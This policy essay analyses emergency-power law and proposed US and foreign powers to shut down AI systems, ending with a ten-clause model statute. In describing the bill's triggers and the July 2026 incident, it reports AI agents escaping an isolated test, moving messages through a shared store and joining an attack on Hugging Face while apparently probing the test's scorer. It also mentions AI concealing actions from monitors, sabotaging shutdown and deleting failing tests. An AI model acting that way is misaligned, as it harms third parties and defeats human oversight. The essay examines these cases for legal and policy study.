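In October 2001 President Bush nevertheless ordered the National Security Agency to intercept, without court orders, some calls and emails between people in the United States and people abroad. After newspapers revealed this in December 2005, the Justice Department argued that Congress could not take away the president's constitutional power to gather intelligence about an enemy in wartime. It also argued that when Congress authorised military force in September 2001, it had passed the kind of statute that the 1978 Act allowed as an exception.

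The second argument is weak because the authorisation of force did not mention surveillance, and the 1978 Act already let the president authorise surveillance without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war. That limit suggests Congress expected to pass a new law if the president needed longer.

The clause did not prevent the surveillance, and no official went to prison for it. Secrecy protected the programme for four years. A federal judge ruled against it in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that anyone had listened to them.

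The 1978 Act still had some influence. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials refused to certify that part of the surveillance was lawful, and Bush changed the programme after they threatened to resign. In January 2007 the government moved it under the secret court, and in 2008 Congress gave it a firmer basis in section 702. Congress also tightened the exclusivity clause, so that only a law that expressly authorises surveillance can create another exception. The clause therefore helped bring the surveillance back under statute, but Congress also legalised much of what Bush had done.

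An exclusivity clause needs records as well as clear wording. India's 2017 shutdown rules were meant to be exclusive, but without records the central government could not tell whether states obeyed them.

The last-resort tests in Canada and Britain have the opposite effect from an exclusivity clause, because they require ministers to turn to other laws first. A legislature can combine the two by requiring ministers to try ordinary measures first and allowing the most severe measures only under the emergency law.

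The main drawback of making a statute the only basis for a power is that it prevents governments from improvising when the statute has a gap. Congress could have made section 122 the only basis for tariffs over a payments problem, which would have made the 2025 tariffs over trade deficits harder to defend. But if a larger crisis had required a tariff above 15 per cent, the president would have had to wait for Congress. Drafters can reduce this risk by including a short emergency exception, like the 15-day rule in the 1978 Act, and requiring a vote in the legislature if the government needs more time.

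## Proposed government powers to shut down AI systems

Since the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, members of Congress have proposed several laws specifying who may order a company to shut down a dangerous AI model, and on what grounds. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a standby power over the most expensive AI systems.

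The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House. But President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

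### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that offers such a system to others online and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

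Read literally, the bill's revenue test would not cover a company's newest model until at least the January after its release, because the model would have earned nothing the year before. A court might avoid this by treating successive models as one technology. The test probably also excludes companies that only publish a model's weights for others to download.

The Secretary would act through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year afterwards, CISA would have to issue a rule updating the definitions of covered companies and systems. It could use this process to fix the revenue test, but an administration could also use it to cover a company it dislikes without a vote in Congress. CISA would not have the authority to change the definition of the trigger this way.

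Each covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output;
- cut off users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure too, but the bill does not require it to act on either consideration.

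The trigger for an emergency order is a "covered incident", which means any of four events:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
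- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or during "other structured testing".

The second event has a high threshold, but the fourth has almost none, since a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. A Secretary who wanted to act against a company could probably find grounds in its ordinary error reports, and the main legal limit would then be the requirement that any order be proportionate. Yet the Secretary could not act before an incident, even with strong evidence that one was coming.

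After a covered incident, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has to agree, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating records, and tells users how the order affects them.
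4. CISA checks that the company has complied.
5. The Secretary reports to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require anyone to publish it.
6. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused.
7. The company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

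A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The higher maximum is nearly 15 times the daily revenue that a company at the revenue threshold earns from its system, about $1.4 million. Few companies would keep a model running while they sued, so the speed of the court matters, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

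Neither the power nor an order made under it would expire. Perez points out that the bill also sets no conditions for resuming service, so a company could fix the fault and still have no right to restart. In these respects the bill resembles the "is informed" letter.

### How the bill would have applied in June and July 2026

The June order followed a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that people would misuse the model, whereas the bill mainly concerns systems that act in ways nobody asked for. The government could argue that a model without working safeguards is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but this is a strained reading of the bill. Researchers had also found the problem by testing the model. Finally, Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so it had earned nothing from the model in 2025.

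The Homeland Security Secretary would therefore have had a weak case for an order, but the Commerce Department could still have sent the same letter. The bill has no exclusivity clause, so export controls would remain available even for incidents it covers.

The July incident was closer to what the bill's sponsors had in mind. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents (AI programs that carry out a task in many steps) that were supposed to work in isolation. Perez describes how they exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not change. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automated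 scorer worked.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

This was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but the bill might not have covered it. The incident began in a test and, as Broadband Breakfast notes, involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such limit and that its test was still running.

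| Question under the bill | Fable 5, June | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company earn $500 million from the system last year? | Not from this model | Not from the unreleased model |
| Was the system available to third parties? | Yes | No |
| Did one of the four events occur? | Doubtful | Yes, loss of control |
| Did it occur outside testing? | Doubtful | Disputed |
| Could an order have worked in time? | Yes | Probably not |

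The draft Lieu published is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters probably did not have this case in mind. Congress could easily amend the testing exclusion to cover agents that escape.

Timing is a harder problem. While the attack was under way, the government could not have known which company to order to stop, and by the time OpenAI knew, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. A shorter reporting deadline and a way to trace an agent to its operator would have helped more than a shutdown power. A separate bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would, according to Giella, direct the government's standards institute to develop ways to track AI agents and verify who built and operates them.

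### Other proposals and existing laws

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut down an AI system. In September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. A single objection blocks such a request, so the episode does not show how a majority would vote.

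Also in September, senators were negotiating a broader bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

On 19 November, three House members from both parties released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would create "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors are still asking experts for comments and have not published the text of the bill.

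In the same week in November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom had vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the governor-elect has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. It also objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the federal outline's "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence would be enough. That is a fair warning to drafters, though recommendations and outlines are usually vaguer than the laws that follow them.

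Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the power became available on 2 August 2026. It controls whether a provider may keep a model on the European market, and Perez notes that no public authority can operate the "stop button" that the Act requires in high-risk systems.

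Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, and its government has declined to create a shutdown power. Ministers who needed to shut down an AI system in a crisis would have to rely on older laws. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act might allow this, if they could meet its conditions.

| Measure | Who could order a halt | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Covered incident | In House committee |
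| AI Emergency Button Act | Main duty falls on developers | Emergency | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Outline only |
| California recommendations | State government | Emergency | No law yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Law |
| Britain | No dedicated power | None | Government has declined to create one |

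Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop a system or service in seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system that is already running. The Korean law dates from 2020 and lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency, because no single agency is responsible for using it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets the state require a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

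None of the 40 specifies who may allow a system to restart. The voluntary accord that the White House and leading AI companies signed in September 2026 contains nothing about halting a system.

### The case for creating the power early

In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should build powers over AI before anyone knows whether those powers will be needed. The approach is appealing because it preserves choice when nobody can predict how fast AI will develop. A government that waits to build these powers may find that it is too late to act, and building them early does not commit it to using them.

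A shutdown also requires engineering work that engineers cannot always do in a crisis. In June, an order restricting foreigners' access led Anthropic to cut off Americans too, because it could not tell the two groups apart. A company that can already suspend one account or one kind of request can comply with a narrow order and keep serving everyone else.

Perez offers some evidence that both the legal authority and the technical means to stop AI systems are missing. He had two AI models from rival companies independently classify 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of them, and nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of those 1,213. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but nobody had provided for one, and in 506 of those 632 the missing element was legal or institutional. In incidents involving physical harm or AI agents, the missing element was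 usually technical.

These figures are less reliable than they appear. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent of cases, and Perez settled the rest under rules fixed in advance. The incident database also contains only reported cases, so it may miss those where someone stopped a system before it did harm. Many of the incidents involved false information or financial loss, for which a national emergency power would be excessive. The study better supports requiring companies to be able to stop their systems than giving a minister the power to order a stop.

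Congress could require companies to have a shutdown capability without also giving the government the power to order its use. Kennedy's bill mainly concerned the capability, while Lieu's would create both together. The capability carries some risk by itself, as India's exam shutdowns suggest. But a company can already switch off a model on its own servers, so the requirement would mainly add more precise ways to do so.

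Another option is to draft the law now and pass it only in a crisis, as Britain did with its pandemic bill. Parliament passed that bill in a few days, but even that may be too slow if AI agents are breaking into other companies' computers, so this approach suits slower dangers better.

### Objections to a shutdown power

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate over kill switches is premature. Giella reports that Gates prefers mandatory monitoring and told NBC News that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that prevents people from shutting them down. The Hugging Face incident partly supports his argument. The agents broke into another company's computers by themselves, but that company's security staff stopped them without a special law, and better monitoring at OpenAI might have caught them sooner.

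Other critics accept that a shutdown could be necessary but doubt that officials would know when to order one. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that proposals leave unclear who would decide, what the order would shut off and when it would be justified. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, make the problem more concrete. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, list questions that an official would have to answer first:

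- Where does the incident originate?
- Which measure would stop it with the least disruption?
- Who controls that measure, and how can the government reach them?
- How will anyone verify that it worked?

In July, nobody could have answered the first of these questions until the attack was over. An official who can't answer them may order something much broader than necessary, such as disconnecting a whole data centre when blocking a few network addresses would be enough.

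Political misuse is a more serious danger. The president can fire the Homeland Security Secretary at will, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon when the June order arrived. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an administration could act on a minor loss of control at a company it disliked and ignore the same fault at a rival. It might not need to issue an order, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests. The threat of a $20 million daily penalty would make informal requests harder to refuse.

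Officials may also act too early because they fear blame. Frazier cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. With that much public concern, an official would risk serious blame by leaving a suspect system running, while a needless shutdown would mostly hurt the company and its customers.

The potential harm from shutting down AI systems grows as more services depend on them, such as hospitals that use a model to sort patients or banks that use one to approve payments. California's vetoed 2024 bill required developers to take account of this risk, and Perez found only one other proposal that did so, the AI Kill Switch Act. He suggests ensuring that hospitals, banks and utilities can provide a minimum service without AI. This would be expensive, but would also protect the public against ordinary failures and cyberattacks.

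An attacker could also try to use the switch. A forged government order could shut down a service that millions of people rely on, so Perez wants companies to authenticate each order and check that the sender has authority to issue it. The AI Kill Switch Act reduces this danger by addressing orders to companies instead of giving the government a remote switch, but it does not specify how companies should verify them. The risk would be much greater if chips needed regular permission from their manufacturer or a regulator to keep working, as some researchers have proposed, because one compromised system could disable many data centres.

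### A design for a shutdown law

These objections are mostly arguments for a narrow law with outside checks. A US law could meet many of them with ten clauses:

1. *Coverage.* The law applies to any system above a computing threshold, including one that a company uses only internally, because the Hugging Face intrusion involved an unreleased model. It also binds the companies that host the system. Organisers of the response to the Conficker computer worm of 2008 had to rely on volunteers, and one of them told reviewers that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

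2. *Trigger.* The Secretary must have reasonable grounds to believe that a named system is causing, or is about to cause, deaths, major damage or break-ins to other computers, and that its developer cannot or will not stop it in time. Canada's "reasonable grounds" test let judges compare ministers' claims with the evidence. A system that escapes from a test counts.

3. *Least disruptive measure.* The order must identify the activity to stop and leave other uses running where possible. Bihar's procedure for internet shutdowns shows that planners can make such exceptions in advance.

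4. *Written evidence.* The order must give reasons, and the government's AI testing centre must publish an assessment within 48 hours, leaving out details that would help attackers. The June letter gave no reasons, and Canada's cabinet acted in 2022 without waiting for a security assessment.

5. *Expiry and renewal.* An order ends after seven days unless a federal court extends it, and after 60 days only Congress can extend it. The court must hear the company, because a court that heard only the government let the bulk collection of phone records continue for years. The Secretary may not issue a new order on the same facts, which would prevent the repeated orders that prolonged Manipur's internet shutdown.

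6. *Appeal and restart.* The company and its business customers can challenge an order at once. The order must say what the company has to fix, and it lapses if the Secretary does not answer a request to restart within five days. In June only a customer sued, and the case ended before a ruling.

7. *Exclusivity.* This law is the only lawful way to stop a company from offering a model to ordinary users on safety grounds. Export controls still apply to transfers of weights and to named foreign buyers. Without this clause, officials could choose the letter with fewer conditions, much as President Trump chose the loosest available law for his 2025 tariffs.

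8. *Records and inquiry.* The government publishes each order within a day, keeps a log of informal requests to delay or restrict a model, and sets up an independent inquiry after every use. Canada's compulsory inquiry revealed the evidence that later helped challengers in court. The log would capture cases like OpenAI's limited release, which a count of formal orders misses.

9. *Control of the switch.* The company's own staff carry out an order after verifying it through a channel agreed in advance, like the contact person at each Indian telecom operator. Such a channel also makes shutdowns quicker, so it is safe only if the other clauses limit when officials may use it.

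10. *Sunset.* The power ends after three years unless Congress renews it, and any order still in force ends with it. Otherwise orders could outlive the law, as they did under section 702.

Several of these clauses resemble Perez's proposals, which include a short expiry, stated reasons, prompt review and conditions for resuming service. He would also let the government act against imminent harm, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act allows action only after an incident has occurred. Acting earlier makes mistakes more likely, so the seven-day limit and the court hearing matter more under his design than under the bill.

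Under such a law, the Secretary could have restricted Fable 5 in June only after finding that Anthropic would not act in time. If the administration is right that Anthropic refused, the order might have been lawful at first. But by 19 June, the government would have had to show a judge what Fable 5 could do that other public models could not, or at least why the danger justified acting against one company. The law would have covered OpenAI's agents in July, but an order would still have come too late to stop the intrusion. It could have prevented further tests until OpenAI had secured them, if there were grounds to expect another escape.

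The 60-day limit is the riskiest clause. If Congress failed to vote in that time, a dangerous model could return to service with its fault unrepaired, though the government could still sue to stop unlawful harm. A longer limit would give Congress more time, but it would also let officials rely on weak evidence for longer. The exclusivity clause is risky too, because it would stop officials from improvising if an AI system caused a kind of harm that Congress had not foreseen.

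### Where AI differs from earlier emergencies

An AI shutdown is much easier to carry out than most emergency measures. South Korea's president needed soldiers to enforce martial law in 2024, and crowds and legislators got in their way. An AI company can withdraw a model worldwide within hours of receiving a letter, before its customers know about the order. The nearest precedent is an Indian internet shutdown, which is also carried out through a few companies. Legal checks therefore have to provide more of the restraint that public resistance provided in South Korea.

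The evidence is also harder to obtain. Anyone in Ottawa could see the trucks in 2022, but an AI model's developer usually knows the most about what the model can do and has a financial interest in keeping it online. Some of the bill's triggers are hard to detect because they depend on a system concealing its actions. Without people who can test models independently, the government will have to choose between trusting the company and acting on suspicion.

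Even a seven-day shutdown order may be long enough to ruin a small business that depends on the model, and an AI agent can do serious damage before a Secretary has consulted two colleagues. A company's own automatic limits, such as holding large payments for an hour or keeping deleted files recoverable, may prevent more harm than a faster government order.

Switching off a model also may not stop what it has started. Perez identifies six places to interrupt an agent: the model, the tools it uses, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If a developer cuts off the model, instructions the model has already issued may still run, and turning off a server can't recall a sent message or reverse a completed trade.

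Copies of a model are the hardest to shut down. Once a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them, other people can run the model on their own or rented machines, and an order to the developer cannot stop them. A government might be able to stop them by ordering the companies that rent out the machines to act, but Perez found no AI law in force that authorises such an order.
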